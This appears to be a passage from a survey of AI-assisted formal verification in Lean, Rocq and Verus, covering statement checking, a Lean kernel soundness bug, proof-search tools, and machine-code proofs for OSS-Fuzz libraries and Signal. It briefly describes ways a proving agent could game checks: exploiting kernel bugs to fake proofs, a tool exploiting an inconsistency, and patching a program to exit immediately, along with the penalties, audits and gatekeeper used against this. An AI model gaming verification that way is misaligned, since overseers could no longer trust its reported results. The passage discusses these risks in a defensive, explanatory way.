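The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check, because it fits on one line and the agents' version implies the one already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification is much harder to check, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib does not yet define. It is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI contributors write and maintain following plans that people direct and review, according to the Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* page. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed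 to have checked the definitions carefully, and he considers Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that they are right.

That evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If the definitions left out a simple group, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and could not be proved. The statement would still be true if the list were too broad, and it might be easier to prove.

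Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. According to Buzzard, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

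Checking a statement takes much less expertise than writing the proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor (2026) reports that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that language models had formalized his own papers correctly. Prove2Me tries to help people who don't read Lean. An agent that has not seen the original source translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, spelling out every condition, and a person compares the translation with the original. This check relies on the translation being accurate.

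### Compiling the code and checking its axioms

Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles. When Anthropic sent him the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to comment on the proof until he had compiled it on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. A full build takes almost six hours on such a machine.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises the other two questions as whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so someone could declare a difficult lemma as an axiom and the rest of the proof would compile. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and most of Mathlib relies on the same three.

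Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, asked all four questions about its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. But two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, and eight theorems now relied on an axiom that their pages did not list. Thirteen descriptions claimed more than the files proved. In this small sample, errors were far more common in the descriptions than in the proofs.

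The Fermat proof needed particular care because Prove2Me compiles each theorem separately and accepts imported lemmas without checking them. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, which confirmed that the final theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool, comparator, checked that the theorem's statement matched the one in a reference file and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted every declaration.

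### A fault in Lean's kernel

These checks had become more important after Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026, before the Fermat run began on 7 August. Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI, and Lean's kernel accepted it although it was invalid. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd.

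Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the fault to nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its elements. It is nested if it uses itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary type. If the original had a parameter that none of its elements used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it.

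An invalid expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Everything follows from `False`, so the fault allowed someone to "prove" any theorem. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because Lean checks the expression before passing it to the kernel. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short proof of `False`.

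The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version checked the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault let this particular expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that fault, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. A second kernel therefore helps most if its authors wrote it independently, and only if users keep it up to date.

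In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) doubts that the extra checking is worth the memory it needs. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found several more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, though the faults were found by a deliberate search rather than through a false theorem that someone had believed.

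A Trail of Bits post, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), describes another bug, since fixed, that made Lean display a tiny false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. An agent under pressure to finish a proof could in principle look for such bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

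*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision and proved that its algorithm cannot accept a proof of `False`, provided that the set theory used in the consistency proof is itself consistent. A bug in the compiler could still cause a wrong answer, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

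Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the current way of passing proofs to external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. Anthropic made small changes to speed up nanoda before running it on the Fermat proof, and the classification proof is more than three times as long.

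## Software proofs in Rocq: lemmas that exist only in the project

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had to write most of their library themselves. People who verify software usually have to do the same, because a theorem about a program mostly concerns functions and data structures that exist only in that program. Rocq's standard library has lemmas about lists and whole numbers, but none about a particular compiler's internal tables.

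Proofs about programs tend to be long and repetitive. A proof about a compiler may have a separate case for every kind of instruction, most of them nearly alike. Recursive functions need induction, and for loops someone has to think of invariants, which are statements that remain true each time the loop runs. *Rango* (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code needed to verify CompCert, a C compiler, is eight times as large as the compiler's own code.

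Lemmas about programs also tend to have larger statements. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 641 lemmas generated from C programs with 1,717 lemmas from mostly mathematical Rocq projects. About half of the program lemmas had more than 100 terms, and about half had more than seven hypotheses. Fewer than 1% of the lemmas from the other projects exceeded either number.

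### A helper lemma that is in no library

CSV files, a common format for tables, double every quotation mark inside a quoted field, so `a"b` becomes `a""b`. Suppose a program has to work out the length of the new text in advance, to reserve enough memory for it. In the following Rocq code, numbers stand for characters, and 34 is the quotation mark:

```coq
Fixpoint escape (s : list nat) : list nat :=
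  match s with
  | [] => []
  | c :: rest => if c =? 34 then c :: c :: escape rest
                 else c :: escape rest
  end.
```

Fixpoint size (s : list nat) (n : nat) : nat :=
  match s with
  | [] => n
  | c :: rest => size rest (if c =? 34 then n + 2 else n + 1)
  end.

Theorem size_correct : forall s, size s 0 = length (escape s).
```

The function `escape` doubles each quotation mark in a text, and `size` goes through the original text keeping a running total, n. For `a"b`, the total goes from 0 to 1, 3 and 4. The theorem states that the final total equals the length of the escaped text.

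The obvious method is induction on the text, but it gets stuck. If the first character is an ordinary letter, the induction hypothesis is `size rest 0 = length (escape rest)`, while the goal is `size rest 1 = 1 + length (escape rest)`. The hypothesis applies only to a total that starts at 0, and here the total starts at 1. Further library lemmas about lists would not help. The proof needs a more general statement:

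```coq
Lemma size_from : forall s n, size s n = n + length (escape s).
```

Induction works for this lemma because the induction hypothesis covers every starting total, including n + 1 and n + 2. The theorem is the case n = 0.

No library can contain `size_from`, because it is about `size` and `escape`, which are new functions. A selector can't suggest the lemma until someone has stated and proved it. After that, it is easy to find, since few other lemmas mention both functions. The project may contain an earlier proof about a different running total, which would show what form the lemma should take but would not supply the lemma itself.

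### CoqHammer

Czajka and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Hammer for Coq*, presented the first complete hammer for a proof assistant with dependent types. Its selector uses the same two learning methods as MaSh, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. For nearest neighbours, the similarity of two statements a and b is

s(a, b) = Σ w(f)⁶

where the sum runs over the features f that they share, and rarer features have a higher weight w(f). The features are the names in a statement and pairs of names that stand next to each other in its structure. Because of the sixth power, a feature with twice the weight counts 64 times as much. A rare name from the user's own project can therefore outweigh many common ones.

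LeanHammer's translator has to make a separate copy of a general lemma for each type it needs. CoqHammer instead turns types into ordinary objects of first-order logic and writes T(x, A) for "x has type A". The type of a function that joins two strings of bits becomes, in simplified form:

if T(x, BitVec(n)) and T(y, BitVec(m)), then T(join(x, y), BitVec(n + m))

One formula thus covers all lengths n and m. The translation leaves out some of Rocq's rules, but CoqHammer, like Sledgehammer, uses the external proof only to identify the facts needed, then searches for a new proof inside Rocq. The search fails if the theorem depends on the principle that every statement is either true or false, which the external provers use but Rocq's basic logic does not include.

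CoqHammer proved 40.8% of the theorems in Rocq's standard library, taking about 40 seconds for each on an eight-processor computer. For each theorem, it could use only earlier theorems and proofs. In an example from Czajka and Kaliszyk, none of Rocq's standard tactics could prove a goal about an element's membership in several joined lists. The prover E found a proof almost at once from six lemmas already in the library, so the only difficulty was finding and combining them.

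### Learning from definitions and proofs just added

Tactician suggests tactics in Rocq and learns from a project as users write it. It records each goal in their proofs and the tactic they used on it. For a new goal, it finds the most similar goals among the 1,000 most recent steps and tries the same tactics. This nearest-neighbour method needs no training, but it can only repeat a tactic exactly, including any lemma names in it.

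*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) added a graph neural network that learns from new definitions instead of new proofs. It computes an embedding for each definition from its contents, starting with the definitions that the others use. For `size_correct`, it would first compute embeddings for `escape` and `size`, then use these to represent the goal. It embeds lemma statements in the same way, so it can suggest `size_from` as soon as that lemma is in the project. However, it can't learn a new tactic from the user's proofs or write a statement of its own.

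The main test used 2,000 theorems from Rocq packages absent from the training data, with ten minutes per theorem on one processor. This goes further than ReProver's test on unseen premises, because whole packages were new. Tactician proved 25.8% of the theorems when it could learn from recent proofs and 15.0% using only the training data. Graph2Tac proved 26.1% with embeddings for new definitions and 17.4% without them. Dividing the ten minutes between the two methods raised the rate to 33.2%, so new proofs and new definitions provide different information.

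Up-to-date information helped most with theorems that depended on at least ten definitions or lemmas missing from the training data. The published comparison leaves out the tlc package, where Graph2Tac had found and exploited an inconsistency. Rocq's kernel accepts proofs that rely on an inconsistency, but they do not show whether the theorems are true.

### Rango: retrieving earlier proofs

Rango gives a language model both the most relevant lemmas from the project and the most relevant finished proofs, and chooses them again before every step. Thompson and colleagues score a finished proof P by how well any one of its goals, sᵢ, matches the current goal, s:

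relevance(P) = max similarity(s, sᵢ)

A long proof can therefore rank first because of a single step. Rango measures similarity by comparing the names in two goals with BM25, the text-search formula that did badly at choosing lemmas for Magnushammer and ReProver. The 1.3-billion-parameter language model writes one tactic at a time. If Rocq rejects a tactic, Rango restarts the proof from the beginning, and it keeps trying until it finds a proof or ten minutes have passed.

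Rango used both proof retrieval and lemma retrieval to prove `memval_inject_compose`, a lemma from CompCert. CompCert's proofs relate a program's memory before and after a compilation step, and this lemma combines two such relations into one. Rango adapted its opening steps from another file's proof of the same fact for single values. It then retrieved a proof that ended by applying the lemma `val_inject_incr`, and separately retrieved the statement of `val_inject_compose`. To finish, it followed the form of the retrieved proof's last step but applied `val_inject_compose` instead.

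To train and test Rango, Thompson and colleagues collected CoqStoq, a set of 196,929 theorems from 2,226 open-source repositories. They kept 10,396 theorems from 12 projects for the main test, more than half of them from CompCert. Rango proved 32.0% of these theorems, and Tactician, which doesn't use a neural network, proved 24.8%. Rango's language model may have seen some of these projects, because they were public when its developers trained it. On two newer projects that it can't have seen, Rango proved 30.1% of the theorems and Tactician 28.3%. Rango's lead in the main test may therefore come partly from memorisation, though the newer projects could also suit Tactician better.

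Thompson and colleagues also trained versions of Rango without one or both kinds of retrieval and tested them on 500 theorems:

| Retrieved material | Theorems proved |
| --- | --- |
| Proofs and lemmas | 150 |
| Proofs only | 145 |
| Lemmas only | 102 |
| Neither | 93 |

Rango proved 48 fewer theorems without retrieved proofs but only five fewer without retrieved lemmas, and the drop of five could be due to chance. This probably understates how much lemmas matter. A finished proof contains the names of the lemmas it uses, so retrieving proofs also helps select lemmas. Rango's lemma retriever was also a simple, untrained text search.

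One version of Rango did no search and gave the model only the lines just before the theorem in its file. It proved 31.3% of the 10,396 theorems, almost as many as the full system. Alternating between the two versions raised the rate to 33.5%. The preceding lines are often enough because authors tend to put similar lemmas together, but those lines can't supply a lemma from another file.

Neural embeddings did much worse than text search at finding proofs, with a rate of 22.0%. A lemma selector can learn from the lemmas that earlier proofs cite, but there is no comparable record of which old proofs would have helped with a new one. Thompson and colleagues therefore used CodeBERT for the embeddings, a general-purpose network that they had not trained for this task.

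### AutoRocq: asking Rocq for context

Rango retrieves material before every step, whether or not the model needs it. AutoRocq, an agent that Tu and colleagues built on GPT-4.1, chooses at each step whether to write a tactic or query Rocq. It can print a definition, check the type of an expression or search for lemmas that match a pattern. The agent also receives the proof so far as a tree of goals, and Rocq's error message if a tactic fails. If it keeps failing on the same goal, it has to search for more context.

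In one of AutoRocq's successes, the goal came from a C program and was to show that an integer i equals 10, given that i lies between −9 and 10 and i² is at least 100. A Rocq expert took 20 minutes to prove this and wrote two helper lemmas about comparing squares, one for negative numbers and one for the rest. AutoRocq searched for statements of the form `_ * _ <= _ * _`, found a suitable lemma in the library and finished in under three minutes, after 48 failed tactics. Better search can therefore sometimes make new helper lemmas unnecessary.

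AutoRocq proved 824 of the 1,717 mostly mathematical lemmas, or 48.0%, compared with 41.6% for Rango. It proved 198 of the 641 lemmas from C programs, or 30.9%. Tu and colleagues had generated these 641 with Frama-C, a tool that turns an annotated C program into statements to prove. A language model suggested the loop invariants, and the researchers discarded any that failed their tests. A false invariant can still pass the tests, so some of the 641 lemmas may have no proof. AutoRocq also started with the invariants already supplied, so much of the inventive work had been done.

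To measure the effect of each component, Tu and colleagues ran several versions of their agent on 70 of the program lemmas. The full agent proved 31. The relative improvements they report imply that it proved 21 without the ability to query Rocq, 27 without error messages and 28 without the tree. Requiring the agent to search after every error reduced the total to 26, perhaps because irrelevant results distracted it.

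The agent also attempted 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions, such as those that copy strings and blocks of memory. It proved 12 by itself and 18 when it could call CoqHammer after a tactic failed. CoqHammer can combine lemmas mechanically, which still helped a language model that could search.

### Splitting a goal until a hammer can prove the parts

In *Planning to Hammer*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) use a language model to invent the missing lemmas and CoqHammer to prove them. Their main example is the theorem that if two vertices v and x both have the largest degree (number of neighbours) in a graph and are not neighbours, then removing x leaves the largest degree unchanged. CoqHammer can't prove this directly.

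GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, and Rocq rejected them all. Each proof had the right plan, which was to show that the largest degree neither rises nor falls, but cited two to five lemmas that did not exist, such as `max_deg_non_increasing`. These lemmas were facts the proof needed, and the model used them as if they were already in the project.

Quarry, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, asks the model to state such lemmas openly. It works in three stages:

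1. The model proposes up to eight ways to split the goal. Each consists of new lemmas and a short proof of the goal from them. Rocq checks the short proof while temporarily accepting the lemmas.
2. A simple formula estimates how hard each lemma will be for CoqHammer, using 28 features such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Quarry chooses the split whose hardest lemma has the lowest estimate.
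3. CoqHammer tries to prove each lemma. If it fails, Quarry splits that lemma in the same way.

The split chosen for the graph theorem has four lemmas. One states that removing a vertex can't raise the largest degree, and CoqHammer proved it directly. Another states that v keeps its degree when x is removed, and its proof required a further lemma about the size of a set. The finished proof has 12 goals, each involving only one or two definitions.

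Zhang and colleagues tested Quarry on 100 theorems from varied Rocq projects, 100 from a project that verifies a graph algorithm, and 58 problems translated from Rust programs. The time limit was ten minutes per theorem.

| System | Varied projects (100) | Graph algorithm (100) | Rust problems (58) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoqHammer alone | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Quarry without CoqHammer | 41 | 23 | 5 |
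| Quarry without difficulty estimates | 51 | 49 | 7 |
| Quarry | 55 | 52 | 9 |

On the graph project, CoqHammer and the version of Quarry without it each proved fewer than a quarter of the theorems. Run separately, they proved 40 theorems between them, while the full system proved 52. Some theorems therefore required both an invented lemma and a hammer to prove it. Splitting a goal turns one that can't be proved from existing lemmas into several that can, but CoqHammer still has to select premises for each invented lemma.

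The difficulty estimates added only two to four proofs on each benchmark. This gain is less certain than the gain from CoqHammer, because each main result comes from a single run and the number of theorems proved varied by up to three across repeated runs with another language model. The Rust problems remained hard, although most of the nine solved needed only one key invariant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lay in finding that invariant rather than in building a long chain of lemmas.

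### Finding and inventing lemmas in Rust systems

Results from outside Rocq help separate the two tasks. Verus verifies Rust programs. Developers write specifications and parts of the proof alongside the code, and Verus sends the remaining goals to an automated prover. For *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) collected 849 tasks from eight verified systems, including operating systems and storage software. For each task, they removed the proof of one function or lemma and asked an agent to write a new one. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an ordinary coding agent, completed 81% of the tasks in about seven minutes each.

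The benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, makes lemmas unusually easy to find because each task is a single file with only the declarations that the original proof relied on, including the statements of its helper lemmas. To see how much this helped, Yang and colleagues removed the helper lemmas from 34 tasks in two projects. Sonnet 4.5 had completed 22 of these tasks with the lemmas and still completed 20 without them, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In this small test, the agent could therefore invent or avoid most of the missing lemmas.

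It did much worse on a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, completing 37% of the tasks. When it failed there, the human proof often used an inductive invariant, a property that each step of a system preserves. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and every step adds 2. To prove that the counter never reaches 5, it isn't enough to assume that its current value is not 5, because a counter at 3 would reach 5 on the next step. The proof needs the stronger statement that the counter is always even. As with `size_from`, the original statement is true but too weak for induction. In a real controller, the stronger statement may have to describe the whole system. The controller's task files are also by far the longest, at about 4,000 lines on average, so their size may explain some of the failures.

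In another project, the agent often had the right lemmas but didn't use them. The developers had hidden some definitions in an operating-system component and provided lemmas about them instead. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat the definitions as necessary, although the lemmas were sufficient.

Finding lemmas is harder when the agent has to work in the original project instead of a prepared file. Yang and colleagues tested this on five tasks that span many files. Sonnet 4.5 completed all three tasks in a smaller project, taking 1.6 times as long as it had with prepared files, but only one of two in an operating system with more than 150 files. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost over 40 dollars before it hit a usage limit.

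Unfinished proofs from the same operating system suggest how much a human plan helps. For 17 functions, developers had written most of a proof but left one or two statements unproved. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these proofs when it started from the developers' work, but only six when it started from scratch. The partial proofs contained finished steps as well as intermediate statements, so the gap reflects more than the difficulty of devising those statements. Newer models have probably narrowed it. Still, together with the failures on the controller, the gap suggests that once an agent can search a project, deciding which intermediate statements to prove accounts for more of the remaining difficulty than finding existing lemmas.

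## OSS-Fuzz libraries and Signal: proofs about compiled programs

AutoRocq and Verus work from a program's source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces. A compiler bug or code added during the build can make a program misbehave even if its source code is correct. In 2024, for example, an attacker hid a backdoor in the test files of the compression library liblzma, and the build script inserted it into the compiled library.

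In autumn 2026, two projects used agents to prove theorems about machine code. Anthropic and the company Theorem covered 123 open-source libraries, and Google DeepMind covered central parts of Signal's encryption.

### From a random test to a theorem

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source libraries, which means it runs them on many random inputs and checks for crashes. Each test starts from a harness, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. The harness for an image library might treat the bytes as a picture file and try to open it.

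Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ different inputs of just 64 bytes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that cover every input below a size limit. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique by fuzzing researchers in Singapore, describe how the method, OSS-Verify, turns a harness into a theorem:

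1. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. The program contains all the library code it needs.
2. The compiler adds checks, known as sanitizers, that stop the program if it does something invalid, such as reading outside the memory it may use.
3. A tool combines the program with Theorem's formal model of RISC-V processors and Linux processes, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
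4. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

Without sanitizers, a C program can read past the end of a buffer and carry on with the wrong data. With them, the same mistake causes a crash, so proving that the program never crashes also rules out such mistakes. In outline, the theorem is:

*For every input x smaller than 64 MB and every environment e that the model allows, the program ends normally when it runs on x in e.*

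An environment determines where the program's data lie in memory and how Linux responds to the program's requests, such as requests for more memory. Because the program must end, the theorem also excludes infinite loops. Some harnesses test more than crashes. For example, a harness might compress the input, decompress the result, and stop with an error if the output differs from the input. For that harness, the theorem also implies that decompression restores the original.

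Once everything is in one program, its machine code and the model fully determine its behaviour, so the proof does not depend on the compiler. Developers also don't have to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification, which OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes as the main advantage of the approach.

### A loop, instruction by instruction

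Suppose a program adds up the bytes in a buffer. Register a0 holds the address of the next byte, and a1 holds the address just after the last one. In RISC-V code, the loop could look like this:

```
loop: beq  a0, a1, done    # stop if a0 has reached a1
      lbu  t0, 0(a0)       # load the byte at address a0
      add  t1, t1, t0      # add it to the total
      addi a0, a0, 1       # move on to the next byte
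      j    loop
```

The model defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. The proof must show that `lbu` never loads a byte from outside the buffer, which requires the invariant start ≤ a0 ≤ a1. The invariant holds at first because a0 is the start of the buffer. If the program reaches `lbu`, the first line has established that a0 ≠ a1, so a0 < a1 and the byte is inside the buffer. Adding 1 to a0 then gives a0 ≤ a1 again. The difference a1 − a0 falls by 1 on each iteration, so the loop ends.

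Real programs contain many such loops, most of them more complicated. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program with 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. The proofs total about 180 million lines, more than four times the length of the classification of finite simple groups. People have to review the theorem and the model, but not the proofs.

The savings in human labour are large. According to Lim and colleagues, the seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, though its proofs establish far more than the absence of crashes. Token use is still a concern, and Lim and colleagues list reducing it among the improvements OSS-Verify needs.

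### What a failed proof reveals

If a1 in the loop above were one byte too high, the last `lbu` would read outside the buffer. The proof would get stuck at that case, and the unproved goal would contain the conditions for the bad read. A proof can also get stuck because the invariant is too weak, so the next step is to look for an input that meets those conditions and makes the program crash.

Claude found hundreds of bugs in this way, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Suppose, for example, that a program reserves 128 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total as a 32-bit number. The total wraps round to 0 when the input reaches 2³²/128 = 33,554,432 bytes, so the program reserves far too little memory. If the program reserved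 32 bytes per byte of input instead, the bug would need an input of about 134 MB, and a theorem limited to inputs of up to 64 MB would not cover it.

When Claude finds a bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that instead. The guarantee applies to the patched version, so users benefit only if the maintainers adopt that patch or an equivalent.

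Patching also gives the agent a way to cheat, since a program that exits immediately never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem discourage this by penalising patches, and they give extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. They also log and audit every patch.

OpenNET describes two further proofs that establish more than the absence of crashes. One shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published description. The other covers a new interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust and verified with Verus. The interpreter gave the same result as CPython, the standard interpreter, on 99.95% of over 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The rest, up to about 850 programs, involved known edge cases. Testing is still useful after the proof because Python has no official formal specification, and the proof can't show that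 the specification written for it matches CPython.

### One way of using a library

A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and the theorem covers only that order. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library of three functions. `h_open` opens a block of data, `h_read` copies the next part of it, and `h_close` closes it. The harness opens the data, requests 64 bytes once, and closes it again. OSS-Verify can prove that this sequence never crashes.

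The library nevertheless contains a bug. `h_read` should limit each request to the number of bytes remaining, but it uses the total size. The two are equal on the first call. If a program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block, the second call should return 24 bytes, but it copies 40, including 16 from beyond the end of the block.

Calling the functions in random order would not solve this, because a program that reads before opening anything crashes through its own fault, and the theorem would then be false even for a correct library. Lim and colleagues propose verification harnesses, which turn the input bytes into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. They express the rules about order in temporal logic. For the example, one rule could be

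G (read → open)

where G means "at every point", so the formula requires that the data be open whenever the program calls `h_read`. An agent works out the rules from the code and documentation, while other agents write the harness and the formulas. A final step compares the two.

Theorems about these harnesses are harder to prove, because the library can be in a different state before each call and there may be any number of calls. For `h_read`, the proof would need an invariant such as pos ≤ cap, where pos is the number of bytes read so far and cap is the total. The faulty version breaks this invariant on the second call, when pos becomes 80 and cap is 64. Lim and colleagues have released verification harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for other researchers' agents. Their example shows that a proved harness can hide a bug, but it uses an artificial library, so it cannot be used to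 estimate how many of the 239 proved harnesses hide one.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the main difficulty lies in specifications and models. They describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about a Lean model of a program applies to the program only if the model is accurate. OSS-Verify avoids this particular risk because its theorems are about the machine code itself.

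### Signal's encryption

A messaging program can leak every message without ever crashing, so Google DeepMind needed a much richer specification for Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verify parts of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. One part, the PQXDH handshake, lets two people agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Another, the Triple Ratchet, keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. In simplified form, each new key is

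kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ, rᵢ)

where H is a function that is practically impossible to reverse and rᵢ is a fresh secret. An attacker who steals k₁₀ can't work backwards to k₉ and read older messages, a property known as forward secrecy. Nor can the attacker compute later keys once the two people have mixed in a fresh secret that the attacker does not know. This is post-compromise security. Both depend on the code as well as the protocol. If a program forgot to delete k₉, for instance, an attacker who copied its memory could read the older messages after all.

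AlphaProof Code has four parts:

- **Specification:** an agent, guided by people, writes Lean specifications of what the code should do.
- **Machine model:** a formal description defines the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones.
- **Provers:** a team of agents searches for proofs without human help.
- **Gatekeeper:** the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so a prover can't make its task easier by changing the statement.

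Chaudhuri and colleagues give symbolic and computational proofs of security. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so someone without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and shows that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of success if certain mathematical problems are hard. The proofs cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake as well as the two properties above. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

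The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report over three million lines, probably because they count only part of the code. The 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of the 6.5 million, but people must check them because the kernel can't, and they are more than four times as long as the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

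DeepMind also tested the system by putting two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code, according to *AlphaProof Code*, a German news article (Schock, 2026). In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, which could just mean that the agents had missed a lemma.

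The test mainly supports the specification. If the specification had been too weak to exclude these bugs, the faulty code would have satisfied it and could not have been proved insecure. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

Schock reports that the whole process took four weeks. The verified program is a harness that covers sessions and messages between two people but not all of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The proof therefore doesn't cover group conversations or the rest of the Signal app.

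### Finding and reusing lemmas

Lim and colleagues describe no hammer or learned selector in OSS-Verify. Claude writes the Rocq proof itself. AlphaProof Code also has no separate selector among its four parts, although its provers may have their own search tools. A hammer might still help, as CoqHammer helped AutoRocq.

A lemma can save a lot of repetition within one program. The C function `memcpy`, which copies n bytes from one place to another, may have hundreds of callers. A lemma can state that if both places have room for n bytes, the function copies the bytes and changes nothing else. The proof for each caller then only has to show that both places have enough room.

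Reusing the lemma in another program is harder. Both programs may contain `memcpy`, but at different addresses, and the compiler may have translated it into different instructions or merged it into the functions that call it. The old proof applies only if the instructions are the same and the lemma holds for any address. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs across shared components as future work for OSS-Verify. The 180 million lines therefore probably include many separate proofs about the same few functions, and no one has yet measured how much work one proof would save on the next. The programs do share Theorem's model of RISC-V and Linux, which did not have to be changed for each library.

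Proofs about source code are easier to reuse than proofs about compiled programs. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents verify C functions one at a time in Rocq. Each function has a contract that states what it requires and what it guarantees, and proofs about its callers rely only on that contract. The proofs still apply if someone recompiles the library.

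In return, users have to trust the compiler or use a verified one such as CompCert. The work was also far from automatic. It took 1,595 agent sessions on the function `lzma_decode`, and people kept control of the models and specifications. The proofs exposed a case of undefined behaviour in liblzma's C code.

Better lemma selection would not remove every difficulty in these proofs, because proof assistants also perform poorly at the routine work of going through a program and generating the statements to prove. According to talk slides from Lean (2026), this work has not scaled well in either Rocq or Lean. The slides present Kraken, a Lean model of the x64 processors in most desktop computers. According to the slides, one of Kraken's developers, Andres Erbsen, has reduced the scaling problem to a minimal example for others to work on.

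### The buffer overflow beneath a verified zlib

The trusted base of a checked proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what its users think it means. An experiment with lean-zip, a zlib implementation that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows why the size of the trusted base matters. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GB gives back the original.

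*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes asking a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not discover that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers tested the program on almost 106 million inputs over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

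The more serious one was in the Lean runtime, a body of C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for its own records. Computers calculate such sizes modulo 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes, and the program then read a file into that space as if it were almost unlimited. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow, because the size of its contents was listed in the file as 2⁶⁴ − 1. The bug affected every version of Lean up to then, and the blogger reports that a fix was on its way.

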